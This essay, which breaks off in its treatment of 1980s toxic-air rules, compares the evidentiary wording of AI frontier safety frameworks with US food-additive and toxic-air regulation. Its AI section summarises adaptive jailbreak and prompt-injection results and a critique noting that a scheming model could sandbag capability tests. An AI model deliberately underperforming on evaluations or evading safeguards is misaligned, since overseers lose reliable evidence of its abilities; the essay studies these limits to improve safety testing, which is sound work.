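# Safety promises and the evidence needed to keep them: when AI and regulatory standards ask for more proof than measurement can give

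## What a safety standard promises and what a test can show

A safety standard is a rule about how safe a product or activity must be before people may sell, run or release it. Governments write such standards into law. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have also written their own, called frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Every standard has an evidentiary bar, which is the amount of proof its wording requires. Some standards require certainty, while others require only careful work. A standard is overstrict when no available measurement method can meet its bar, though its goal may still be desirable.

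Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), one of the first frameworks, is a clear example. In it, the company behind the Claude models committed not to deploy its next, more dangerous class of models "until thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". Red-teaming is testing in which experts try to make a system fail or cause harm. Later in the policy, Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet "truly upper-bound" what a generative model can do.

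Whether these statements conflict depends on what "finds no risk" means. If it means that experts looked for risk and found none, a company can keep the promise by hiring good experts and giving them time. If it means that experts established that there was no risk, no company could have kept the promise in 2023, because no one could put an upper limit on a model's abilities. The policy's detailed clauses are closer to the first, weaker reading, since they require at least many dozens of hours of expert effort per topic without anyone extracting seriously useful help. Someone who read only the summary sentence could reasonably have expected the stronger one.

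### A scale of wordings

The phrases drafters use to set safety standards differ in what they cover as well as in how strict they are. A phrase can concern an outcome (whether harm occurred), a state of knowledge (whether anyone has good grounds to believe the system is safe) or conduct (whether the developer behaved properly).

| Wording | What it judges | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Outcome | No harm, ever; in advance, only a proof that covers every use |
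| Demonstrate | State of knowledge | Positive evidence of safety that persuades someone besides the developer |
| Rule out | State of knowledge | Evidence that excludes every plausible way the danger could exist |
| Reasonable assurance | State of knowledge | Enough evidence for high confidence, with some doubt left over |
| Strong argument | State of knowledge | A reasoned case, with evidence behind it, that survives informed criticism |
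| Reasonable care | Conduct | The precautions a reasonable person would take |
| Best efforts | Conduct | A serious attempt, whatever came of it |

The order is approximate. Some contract lawyers would put "best efforts" above "reasonable care", since "best" suggests everything a party is able to do. How much proof "demonstrate" requires depends heavily on what is being demonstrated. One success demonstrates that a model can do something dangerous, but demonstrating that it cannot means ruling the danger out.

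The distinction that matters most in practice is between requiring knowledge and requiring conduct. A developer who takes every sensible precaution but still learns little about its model has met a standard of reasonable care but not one of reasonable assurance. A reckless developer can keep a guarantee by luck, without any evidence, so a guarantee requires proof only when someone must show before release that it will be met.

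People also confuse the levels, sometimes in ways that help their own side. Opponents of a 2024 California AI bill said that it would make developers "prove" or "guarantee" safety. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the text at that point called for "reasonable assurance" and explicitly said that this did not mean full certainty.

### What auditors mean by assurance

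Accountants have precise definitions for the middle of the scale. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers practitioners who vouch for something other than historical accounts, such as a company's sustainability report. It defines two levels of confidence in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong.

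For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion on how well the subject meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a weaker conclusion, which states only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material error. A clean red-team report resembles this weaker form because experts looked within limits of time and method and found nothing. Readers are mistaken if they treat it as a positive opinion that the model is safe.

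Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because, according to the IAASB, practitioners test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB treats the level of risk as a matter of professional judgment, not precise measurement. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), likewise describes reasonable assurance in *AS 1000* (2024) as a high but not absolute level of assurance, which auditors obtain by applying "due professional care". Due care concerns what the auditor does and how well. The profession therefore openly relies on a standard of conduct to support its standard of knowledge.

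Legislators and AI companies that borrow the phrase "reasonable assurance" can easily overlook two parts of the audit system. First, auditors need suitable criteria, meaning an agreed basis for judging what they examine. The IAASB adds that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so if experts do not agree on how to measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, asking for less confidence does not solve the problem. Second, auditors who cannot get enough evidence decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

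### What a clean record proves

For some claims the gap between promise and test has a size that anyone can calculate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that still sits comfortably with a clean record, statisticians commonly ask which *p* would make such a record a one-in-twenty event:

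(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If no failures occur in *n* trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators expect companies to use this rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reports zero events should also be asked how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

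Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. With 2,100 prompts and no failures, the bound falls to one in 701. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.61 million at 99% confidence, a figure that *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives for software in general. A single failure raises the 95% requirement to roughly 4.7 million. Even one in a million may not be strict enough, because a system used a billion times would still fail about a thousand times.

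Small tests are especially bad at detecting rare harms. A model that produces a harmful answer once in ten thousand prompts would produce none in a 520-prompt test about 95% of the time.

Testing still has value, as Kaur argues at length. For a harm that appears in one answer in a hundred, requiring 299 prompts without a harmful answer keeps the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Testers can also learn more from each trial. If an expert attack campaign would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. For a harm that appears once in a thousand answers, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds by the same factor.

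Those success rates are invented for illustration. Measuring real ones requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their methods succeed against them.

### Where the formula stops applying

The rule of three assumes independent trials under the same conditions as real use. Test sets often violate independence because their writers produce many prompts from one template, which makes the answers correlated. Kaur calculates that with groups of 25 related prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, a test's effective sample size is about 29% of its nominal size. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when software runs may be correlated, a long record without failures can leave an assessor no more confident than before, because there may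 be an unwelcome reason for the lack of failures that only another kind of evidence can rule out.

Attackers violate the assumption that prompts are drawn at random. They try something, watch the response and adjust, and once an attack works they use it again. A failure rate of one in a million provides little reassurance against someone who can search for the failing case and then repeat it at will. For the same reason, by Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the response to the last, has run only one trial.

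Recent experiments have measured how much worse AI safeguards perform when attackers adapt to them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports tests of safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. One guard kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero but failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers attacks that plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Across several defences on one small open model, the best attack's success rate averaged 21.7% when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted. These percentages come from research set-ups, and a company with several layers of defence may do better, but fixed tests alone can't show how much better.

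A test can also miss an ability that a model has. Bringing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, takes effort and money. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied how much computing a model could use on each task, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Models solved about 8% of a set of hacking tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. For current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks a model could complete four times out of five from about two hours of skilled human work to about 14. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have wrongly concluded that the model could not reliably complete the longer tasks.

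AISI treats a score as a lower bound as long as more computing keeps improving it. On a health benchmark, scores leveled off within the usual budget, so a failure on that benchmark is better evidence of a real limit, at least with the methods testers have tried.

More computing would not help if a model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind had offered a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) claiming that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or work covertly against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that low test scores set a lower bound on the model's ability and are not trustworthy evidence that it lacks the ability. The paper also calls the argument circular, because a model with even modest awareness of its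 situation could recognise a test of that awareness and have reason to fail it. The tests therefore work only if the ability is already absent. This objection applies whether or not the model sandbagged, because the tests could not distinguish sandbagging from inability.

Finally, a test may measure the wrong thing. Nobody can run the real experiment on whether AI helps amateurs build a biological weapon, so researchers use proxies, and the proxies disagree. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

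*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial run in a physical laboratory. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous or proxy task with and without an AI model. In this one, 153 novices had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

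Only nine people succeeded, too few for this result to be reassuring. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models date from mid-2025, so the trial can rule out little about their successors. Still, the same models would have looked alarming on the question-and-answer scores and nearly harmless in the trial. A standard that only requires testers to "rule out serious uplift" lets them choose which proxy to use, and that choice can determine much of the result.

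Combining many kinds of evidence can help a developer to some extent, but software engineers have tried this before. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back after twenty years and recall that each form of argument they had examined, from testing to good engineering practice, ran into limits as the requirements became stricter.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

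A safety standard can demand proof that nobody can supply. The hypothesis is that such strict wording leads the people bound by the standard, or the officials who enforce it, to abandon the commitment later or quietly reinterpret it more often than they would if the evidence could meet the requirements.

Abandonment means removing a commitment or ceasing to apply it. A legislature abandons a rule by repealing it, and a regulator does so by leaving it on the books but never enforcing it. Quiet reinterpretation means narrowing what a commitment means or covers without saying that no one could meet the original. For example, a company might promise to show "no risk" and later report "no significant risk" as though the two were the same. Open revision means changing a commitment publicly and giving a reason, which may not be the real one. The categories can overlap, since a company that deletes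 a promise and explains why has abandoned it by open revision.

How much pressure an unmeetable requirement creates depends on the standard's default rule, which determines what must happen when the evidence is inconclusive. A default of stopping turns the requirement into a ban, which somebody will soon want lifted. If the default is to carry on, the requirement burdens nobody and may survive for decades without effect. The hypothesis therefore applies mainly to standards whose default is to stop.

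Several findings would count against this explanation. Officials might apply an overstrict standard as written for many years. Measurement might improve enough to meet the standard. Promises that were easy to check might disappear as often as promises that were impossible to prove, in which case strictness would not explain why they disappear. Or whoever made a promise might back away from it before trying to prove it, which would suggest some other motive.

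There are four obvious rivals:

- **Cost.** The proof was available, but at a price that the promisor or the public would not pay. Retreat should then follow the bills, and subsidies or cheaper methods should prevent it.
- **Competition.** A company drops a promise because others never made it. Retreat should then cluster around rivals' releases and take measurable promises along with unmeasurable ones.
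- **Politics.** Opponents win, or a government changes. The wording may matter here mainly as ammunition. In California, Brookings judged, the false claim that developers would have to prove safety probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill. A standard can evidently fall because people think it overstrict, whether or not it is.
- **New knowledge.** The danger turns out to be smaller than the drafters believed, or different in kind, and a sensible person would have changed the text anyway.

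These explanations are hard to separate because they can operate together. A company under competitive pressure will find an unprovable promise the easiest to drop, and may sincerely cite the lack of proof as its reason. A handful of well-documented cases can show whether the lack of proof came before the retreat and whether the people involved treated it as a reason. They cannot establish how often overstrict standards fail, partly because standards that work smoothly leave fewer records.

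Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. What did the text promise? The exact words matter, because a summary and its detailed clauses may set different bars.
2. What could anyone measure at the time, and with how much confidence?
3. What was the default rule when the evidence was inconclusive?
4. Who could change the text? Amending a statute takes a legislature, whereas Anthropic required only its own board's approval, after consultation with a trust that it had set up.
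5. What happened, and in what order relative to attempts at proof, rising costs, rivals' moves and changes of government?

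## The US ban on cancer-causing food additives, 1958 to 1996

In 1958 the US Congress began requiring companies to show that a new food additive was safe before they used it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces most of the law, read "safe" as a "reasonable certainty of no harm". Cooper (1985), a former chief counsel of the agency, writes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that nobody took this to mean zero risk. Congress also set a much stricter rule for cancer, the Delaney Clause, named after its sponsor, Representative James Delaney of New York. It bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause has no minimum dose and makes no allowance for benefits. Congress added a similar clause for colour additives in 1960, and a third covers drugs for animals that people eat.

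The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) describes how the rule was added to the law late and in a hurry. The FDA at first opposed it, arguing that the general standard already kept out harmful additives and that there was no reason to single out one disease. A House committee then reported a bill without the rule. In the two weeks before the floor debate, Delaney persuaded the committee to add it, and the FDA's parent department withdrew its objection, writing that a mention of cancer might "allay any lingering apprehension". Only one member of the House openly opposed the clause, saying that it would be "impossible to administer".

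In 1960, Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, gave the scientific case for an absolute rule. The D.C. Circuit appeals court quoted his testimony at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Flemming said nobody could tell him "with any assurance at all" how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He argued that officials should therefore limit their judgment to whether a substance caused cancer in test animals. If scientists later found a sound basis for setting limits, he said, his department would ask Congress for the authority to set them.

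Congress banned cancer-causing additives because no one could measure a safe dose. A company whose additive caused tumours could not argue that the dose was harmless. It could avoid the ban only by showing that none of the substance reached the food. No chemist can show that, because every detection method has a limit, and a clean result means only that any residue is below it.

### How better chemistry widened the ban

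The clause applies only to substances that cause cancer and count as food additives. Under the law, additives include anything that "may reasonably be expected" to become part of food, including chemicals that seep out of a bottle or a wrapper. In practice, officials seldom had reason to regulate a chemical that nobody could find in food, so the ban's reach depended largely on what the instruments of the time could detect.

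Those instruments became far more sensitive. Merrill (1978), in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, puts the smallest detectable amount at 50 parts per million in 1958 and at parts per trillion twenty years later. One part per trillion is 50 million times less than 50 parts per million. Merrill took the figures from a newspaper article, and limits vary from chemical to chemical, so they show only the rough scale of the change. The FDA's own statements also indicate that detection improved. In 1977 it was using a method that could detect 10 parts per billion of one plastic ingredient in soft drinks, and in 1982 it wrote that chemists could identify many substances at around one part per billion.

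Suppose a wrapper leaks a carcinogen into food at one part per million. By Merrill's figures, a chemist in 1958 would not have detected it, and the wrapper would have stayed on the market. A chemist in 1978 would have detected it easily, and the clause would have required a ban, even though the wrapper and the risk to anyone who ate the food were the same.

Scientists were also finding more carcinogens, and traces of each one could trigger the ban. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that in 1958 scientists knew of only four substances that caused cancer in people, but that by 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 that caused it in animals.

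Meanwhile, regulators were learning to estimate small risks using quantitative risk assessment. Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million risk in the laboratory, since by the rule of three that would take about three million animals. Researchers instead give high doses to a small number of animals and extrapolate to lower doses. In the simplest model, the extra risk is proportional to the dose. If 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day caused tumours in an extra one in ten animals, the one-in-a-million dose would be 100,000 times smaller, or 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day. Other plausible models give different answers, so regulators usually choose a cautious model and treat its result as an upper limit on the risk.

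### What "no residue" means

Congress made the first exception to the ban in 1962. Farmers used a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol, or DES, to make livestock grow faster, and scientists believed it caused cancer in animals. After 1958 the FDA refused to approve new feed additives of this kind, but a few companies with earlier approvals kept selling theirs. The exception, known as the DES proviso, allows a carcinogen in animal feed if an FDA-approved test finds "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs.

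Representative Leonor Sullivan warned at the time that better tests would find residues the old ones had missed. She pointed out that this had already happened with hormone-treated chickens, and that the government had then spent $10 million removing them from the market. The House voted down her amendment to delete the proviso.

If "no residue" meant none at all, nobody could ever use the exception. The FDA said so in 1977, calling that reading a "Catch-22". It developed an alternative in a series of proposals during the 1970s. The agency starts with the amount of residue in a person's whole diet that would carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. It then adjusts that amount for how much of each food people eat, and requires the drug's maker to supply a test sensitive enough to detect residues at the resulting level. Anything below that level counts as "no residue". The assumptions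 are cautious. In the 1979 version, the FDA assumed that a person eats the maximum residue every day for life, in a diet that is one-third meat.

This was sensible policy, but it meant the FDA could report "no residue" even when a chemist had found one. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered whether the law allowed this in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). It concluded that the FDA could reject a test that was too crude and did not have to adopt the most sensitive one available. But once an approved test had found a residue, however small, the exception no longer applied.

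In a footnote the lawyers conceded that the practical result might be much the same either way. The FDA could not ignore what a test found, but it could approve one only just sensitive enough to detect a significant risk, which would miss smaller ones.

### Exceptions, one word at a time

The FDA also loosened the ban by reinterpreting other words in the law. It had been stricter in 1977, when it moved to ban a plastic soft-drink bottle over leaks of acrylonitrile, a suspected carcinogen. The manufacturers had redesigned the bottle until no leak was detectable at 10 parts per billion, but the FDA calculated from tests on the older design that some acrylonitrile must still be getting through. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Monsanto v. Kennedy*, holding that officials could decline to call a substance a "food additive" if the amount was clearly too small to matter.

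The ban's clause for colours that people do not swallow depends on tests that are "appropriate" to the product's use. Lead acetate, the colouring in a popular hair dye, contains lead, which causes cancer in animals that eat it. A radioactive tracer study found that each application sent half a microgram of lead through the scalp, compared with the 35 micrograms or more normally in people's blood. In 1980 the FDA decided that feeding studies were not appropriate for judging a hair dye, and allowed lead acetate.

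The FDA later narrowed its reading of "additive". No manufactured chemical is perfectly pure, and during the 1960s and 1970s the agency generally banned additives that contained a carcinogenic impurity, except for lead and arsenic, which are present in practically everything. Under the constituents policy, which the FDA published in 1982, the clause applies only if the additive as a whole causes cancer in tests. The FDA judges impurities under the general safety standard instead, using a cancer risk of one in a million as its benchmark. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in 1984, in *Scott v. FDA*.

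In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it caused cancer in animals. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead (Turner 1998, *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*). Merrill gives the concentration of saccharin in soft drinks as about 400 parts per million, at least 40,000 times that of the acrylonitrile from the bottles. The two chemicals may differ in potency, so the ratio does not compare their dangers, but it suggests that the size of the exposure had little to do with which product stayed on the market.

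### The courts refuse an exception for trivial risks

By the mid-1980s the FDA had found ways round the clause for packaging, impurities and a hair dye, but it had not yet approved an additive that itself caused cancer in the valid tests the clause called for. In 1986 it approved two, the cosmetic dyes Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid the approvals, but claimed an inherent power to ignore trivial risks under what lawyers call a *de minimis* exception.

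Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won. The D.C. Circuit accepted the risk figures for the sake of argument and agreed that the risks were trivial. It said that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days carried nine times the risk of the red dye. The judges also recognized that the clause could make people less safe, because a manufacturer barred from using a very weak carcinogen might switch to a dye that was more dangerous in some other way. Earlier that year, the same court had read the Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" as allowing some risk.

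The judges still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Congress had told the agency to weigh several factors for every other hazard, but its rule for cancer had only one condition and one consequence. Scientists had also asked a House committee for power to permit minute amounts, and the committee had refused. The judges thought that Congress might have had intelligible reasons: cancer alarmed the public, members considered colours almost worthless, and Congress could change the rule if the science changed. They wrote that the moment for such a change "may well have arrived", but that it was not for a court to make it.

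While the case was pending, the FDA had issued new notices with a second argument. It claimed that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a dye could cause cancer in laboratory animals without "inducing" it in the legal sense. This was much closer to quiet reinterpretation than the FDA's first argument, in which the agency had at least admitted the conflict with the text. The court rejected the second argument as the same question "in a new guise".

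### Pesticides and the 1996 Act

The Delaney Clause caused the most trouble with pesticides, which its drafters had hardly considered. A 1954 law let officials weigh risks against benefits for pesticide residues on raw crops. Residues in processed food counted as additives, and so fell under the clause, only if processing raised them above the level allowed on the raw crop, as can happen when grapes become raisins. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over these decisions in 1970, applied the clause whenever processing concentrated a residue at all. It also refused to permit a pesticide on a raw crop if it could not permit that pesticide in the processed food.

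According to the same National Research Council study, 53 of the 289 pesticides in use on food caused tumours in animals. The EPA rejected new applications for such chemicals where residues concentrated, but it had never used the clause to revoke an existing permission. As a result, older and sometimes more dangerous pesticides stayed on the market while the clause kept out weaker carcinogens that might have replaced them.

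The Council also compared the clause with a single cancer-risk limit of one in a million for both raw and processed food. *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (Bauer, 1997) summarises the results, which cover 28 of the 53 pesticides. Strict enforcement of the clause would have cut the estimated cancer risk from diet by about 55% and revoked 51% of existing permissions. The single limit would have cut the risk by 98% and revoked only 32% of permissions, because it applied to the largest risks whether they were in raw or processed food.

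In 1988 the EPA adopted its own exception for risks below one in a million, arguing that *Public Citizen* had concerned only colours. It then declined to revoke permissions for four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) that it had approved before there was evidence that they caused cancer. The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), finding the clause "clear and mandatory" and holding that only Congress could change it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993 (EPA, 1994).

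The EPA now expected to withdraw permissions for about 35 pesticides, more than a tenth of those in use on food crops. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation spoke of a "disaster", but a spokesman for the California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers could probably find alternatives to the four in the case. The threat to farmers also turned out to be smaller than it first seemed. In 1994 the EPA accepted evidence that raisins, which processors wash, typically carried less mancozeb than fresh grapes, so the clause did not apply to them.

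Congress had been considering a replacement since at least 1989, when Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a risk limit of one in a million, but the first Bush administration wanted benefits to count as well. In 1996 the House passed the Food Quality Protection Act by 417 votes to none, and the Senate passed it without opposition. The Act removed pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer applied to them. It replaced zero risk with a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for raw and processed food, which the accompanying committee report equated with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. It also added an extra tenfold margin for infants and children, and left some room for considering benefits.

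Newspapers reported that Congress had repealed the Delaney Clause. Turner objects that Congress repealed nothing, and that the new standard was stricter than the old one for raw crops. He is right about the text of the law, but for carcinogens that became concentrated in processed food, Congress replaced an absolute ban with the phrase the FDA had been using for ordinary additives all along.

### What remains

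A separate bill to soften the clauses for food, colours and animal feed failed in committee in 1996, and those clauses are still law. In January 2025 the FDA used the colour clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food and medicines taken by mouth. The dye causes cancer in male rats, which is enough under the clause even though, according to the agency, the mechanism does not occur in people.

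The FDA has since withdrawn permission for specific uses of three industrial solvents (methylene chloride, ethylene dichloride and trichloroethylene) as colour additives or in making them, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). The agency cited both the clause and the fact that industry had abandoned the uses, so enforcement here probably cost companies very little.

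### The case for an absolute rule

Turner argues that scientists can find out whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, but that how much cancer the public should accept is a political question. He defends the clause because it leaves that question to elected politicians. Otherwise, he says, an agency ends up settling scientific disputes by regulatory fiat and calling the result "safe". A campaign group that opposed the 1996 Act thought "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer", and other defenders value a blunt rule because companies cannot bargain over it.

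The distrust of risk estimates is partly justified. Confirming a risk of one in 19 billion by observation would take about 57 billion people without a single case, so the figure can only come from a model. Cooper reports that in 1985 the FDA's own food-safety centre thought no such estimate was possible for five disputed colours, because nobody knew which component caused the cancer or how much of it passed through the skin. The health secretary's office overruled the centre and sent the question to a panel of other scientists. A sceptic could fairly wonder whether the numbers were produced to suit that office. But the panel used cautious assumptions, and even if its estimate was a thousand times too low, the orange dye's risk would still be below one in a million.

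The claim of simplicity is weaker. Officials could not use judgment about the dose, but they still used it to decide what counted as an "additive", an "appropriate" test or a "residue". Even the finding that a substance caused cancer was open to interpretation, since the FDA generally looked for malignant tumours while the EPA sometimes counted benign ones. Turner himself suggests that the EPA could have avoided most of the conflict over pesticides by setting higher limits for raw crops. The agency had refused such requests because its rules tied the limit to the residue that farming was likely to leave. Raising the limit to escape the clause would have done little to make the system more transparent.

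Pressure on industry did bring real gains. The bottle makers redesigned their product, and manufacturers of another plastic, polyvinyl chloride, developed a way to remove nearly all of its carcinogenic ingredient. The Council's comparison suggests that a uniform risk limit would have achieved more for pesticides, though its percentages come from the kind of model that the clause's defenders distrust.

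The history only partly supports the hypothesis about overstrict standards. Officials did retreat from a requirement that no test could satisfy, and they gave advances in chemistry as a reason. Cooper, who took part in some of the decisions, traces the loosening through twelve years and four administrations, so politics alone is unlikely to explain any step before the last. Most of the retreat was also open, with reasons in the official record; the clearest case of officials quietly abandoning the requirement is the EPA's failure to revoke old permissions. But chemistry was not the only reason for the retreat. Exceptions came where the ban threatened something that people valued, such as cheap meat, diet drinks or crops, whereas the absolute rule for dyes has lasted for more than sixty years.

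Better measurement made the standard harder to keep. "None" had always meant "none that we can detect", so each new instrument tightened the rule without a vote in Congress. A promise that an AI model has no dangerous capability would work the same way, since testers who spend more on elicitation tend to find more. A company that made this promise could also choose a less sensitive test, an option that the Justice Department's lawyers noticed in 1995.

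## The US law on toxic air pollutants, 1970 to 1990

In 1970 Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act. Section 112 now required the EPA to list air pollutants that could cause deaths or serious, lasting illness, and to limit factories' emissions of each one to a level that "provides an ample margin of safety to protect the public health".

The Senate had wanted something closer to the Delaney Clause. Graham (1985), in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, recounts that the Senate bill banned all emissions of a listed pollutant unless the EPA could show that an exception would do no harm. The senators expected the ban to apply to a few substances, such as asbestos and mercury. The House bill had no such section, and the Nixon administration asked the negotiators to drop it. The negotiators kept the section but replaced the ban with a requirement for an "ample margin of safety", and left the level to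 the "judgment" of the EPA's administrator. The text did not say whether he could consider cost.

Congress set no deadline for listing a pollutant, but once the EPA listed one, it had 180 days to propose limits and another 180 to make them final. Anyone could sue if it was late. The agency could avoid setting limits only by finding that the pollutant "clearly is not" hazardous. Graham doubts that it could ever have made that finding, because it would have had to prove a negative.

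When a pollutant has a safe dose, regulators can provide a margin of safety by setting the limit well below that dose. But the EPA assumed that any exposure to a carcinogen adds some risk, so a literal reading of the requirement would allow only a limit of zero. The agency estimated in 1979 that zero emissions would end steelmaking, oil refining and electricity generation from coal or nuclear power, among other things. Judge Robert Bork wrote in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that every pollutant the EPA had listed or intended to list, except mercury, was a carcinogen with no known threshold.

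### Eight pollutants in twenty years

| Pollutant | EPA listed it | First final limits |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, beryllium, mercury | March 1971 | April 1973 |
| Vinyl chloride | December 1975 | October 1976 |
| Benzene | June 1977 | June 1984, for one type of source |
| Radionuclides | December 1979 | Between 1985 and 1990 |
| Arsenic | By June 1980 | Between 1985 and 1990 |
| Coke oven emissions | 1984 | After 1990 |

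The EPA drew up a list of 37 priority candidates in 1977. By the time Congress replaced the system in 1990, the agency had listed eight pollutants and finished limits for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

Listing a pollutant started the legal deadlines for regulating it, and part of the delay came before listing. The EPA put off listing vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, from May 1974 until December 1975. David Doniger, a lawyer who later argued the vinyl chloride case for environmentalists, thought the agency wanted to avoid the deadlines. He wrote that officials were reluctant either to "flout the literal meaning" of the section or to close an industry. By 1984, after a lawsuit over its slowness, some EPA staff thought the agency had been "burned on benzene". It was holding back new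 listings until it had limits ready to propose, and publishing notices of "intent to regulate" instead. This was legal, but it left known carcinogens off the list.

Officials also began to require more evidence before listing a pollutant. They had based the 1971 listings on a fairly simple judgment about how severe and widespread the harm was. By the early 1980s they wanted a full health assessment, which took one to two years to write and another three to six months to be approved by a board of outside scientists. By June 1983 the EPA had started 19 of these assessments for its 37 candidates, and the board had approved two. Congress had told the agency to act on hazards it "may reasonably" anticipate, but Graham thinks the elaborate review gave the impression that a listing needed scientific consensus or conclusive proof. He attributes much of the caution to the consequences a listing would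 have.

Frontier safety frameworks similarly tie action to a formal declaration. If a company must take drastic steps once it declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has a reason to delay the declaration and ask for more evidence.

### Vinyl chloride and the meaning of "safe"

When the EPA finally proposed limits for vinyl chloride in 1975, it acknowledged that section 112 might require zero emissions. It called that "neither desirable nor necessary", because a ban could close a whole industry to remove a risk of unknown size. It instead read the section as letting it require the best available control technology wherever the cost of closure would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

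The 1976 limits cut emissions by about 95%. The EPA had estimated that, without controls, vinyl chloride would cause from less than one to 20 cancers for each year of exposure among the 4.6 million people living near the plants. With 5% of the emissions left, the upper figure falls to about one. The law required an ample margin of safety, but the agency never said whether one cancer a year met that requirement.

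The Environmental Defense Fund sued. To settle the case, the EPA proposed in 1977 to lower one of the limits from 10 parts per million to 5 and to adopt zero emissions as a goal. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in January 1985, saying that no technology had been shown to do consistently better than the existing limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) challenged the withdrawal.

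In July 1987 the full D.C. Circuit rejected both sides' readings of the law. The NRDC argued that the EPA had to require zero emissions whenever it could not identify a harmless level. Bork wrote for the court that Congress had considered and dropped a similar rule, and that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He also thought Congress could not have meant to shut down much of American industry without any member mentioning it.

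The court also rejected the EPA's reading. When a judge asked about a pollutant certain to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA's lawyer said the agency could set the limit at 99 if going lower cost too much. The court took this to mean that the EPA had substituted feasibility for health.

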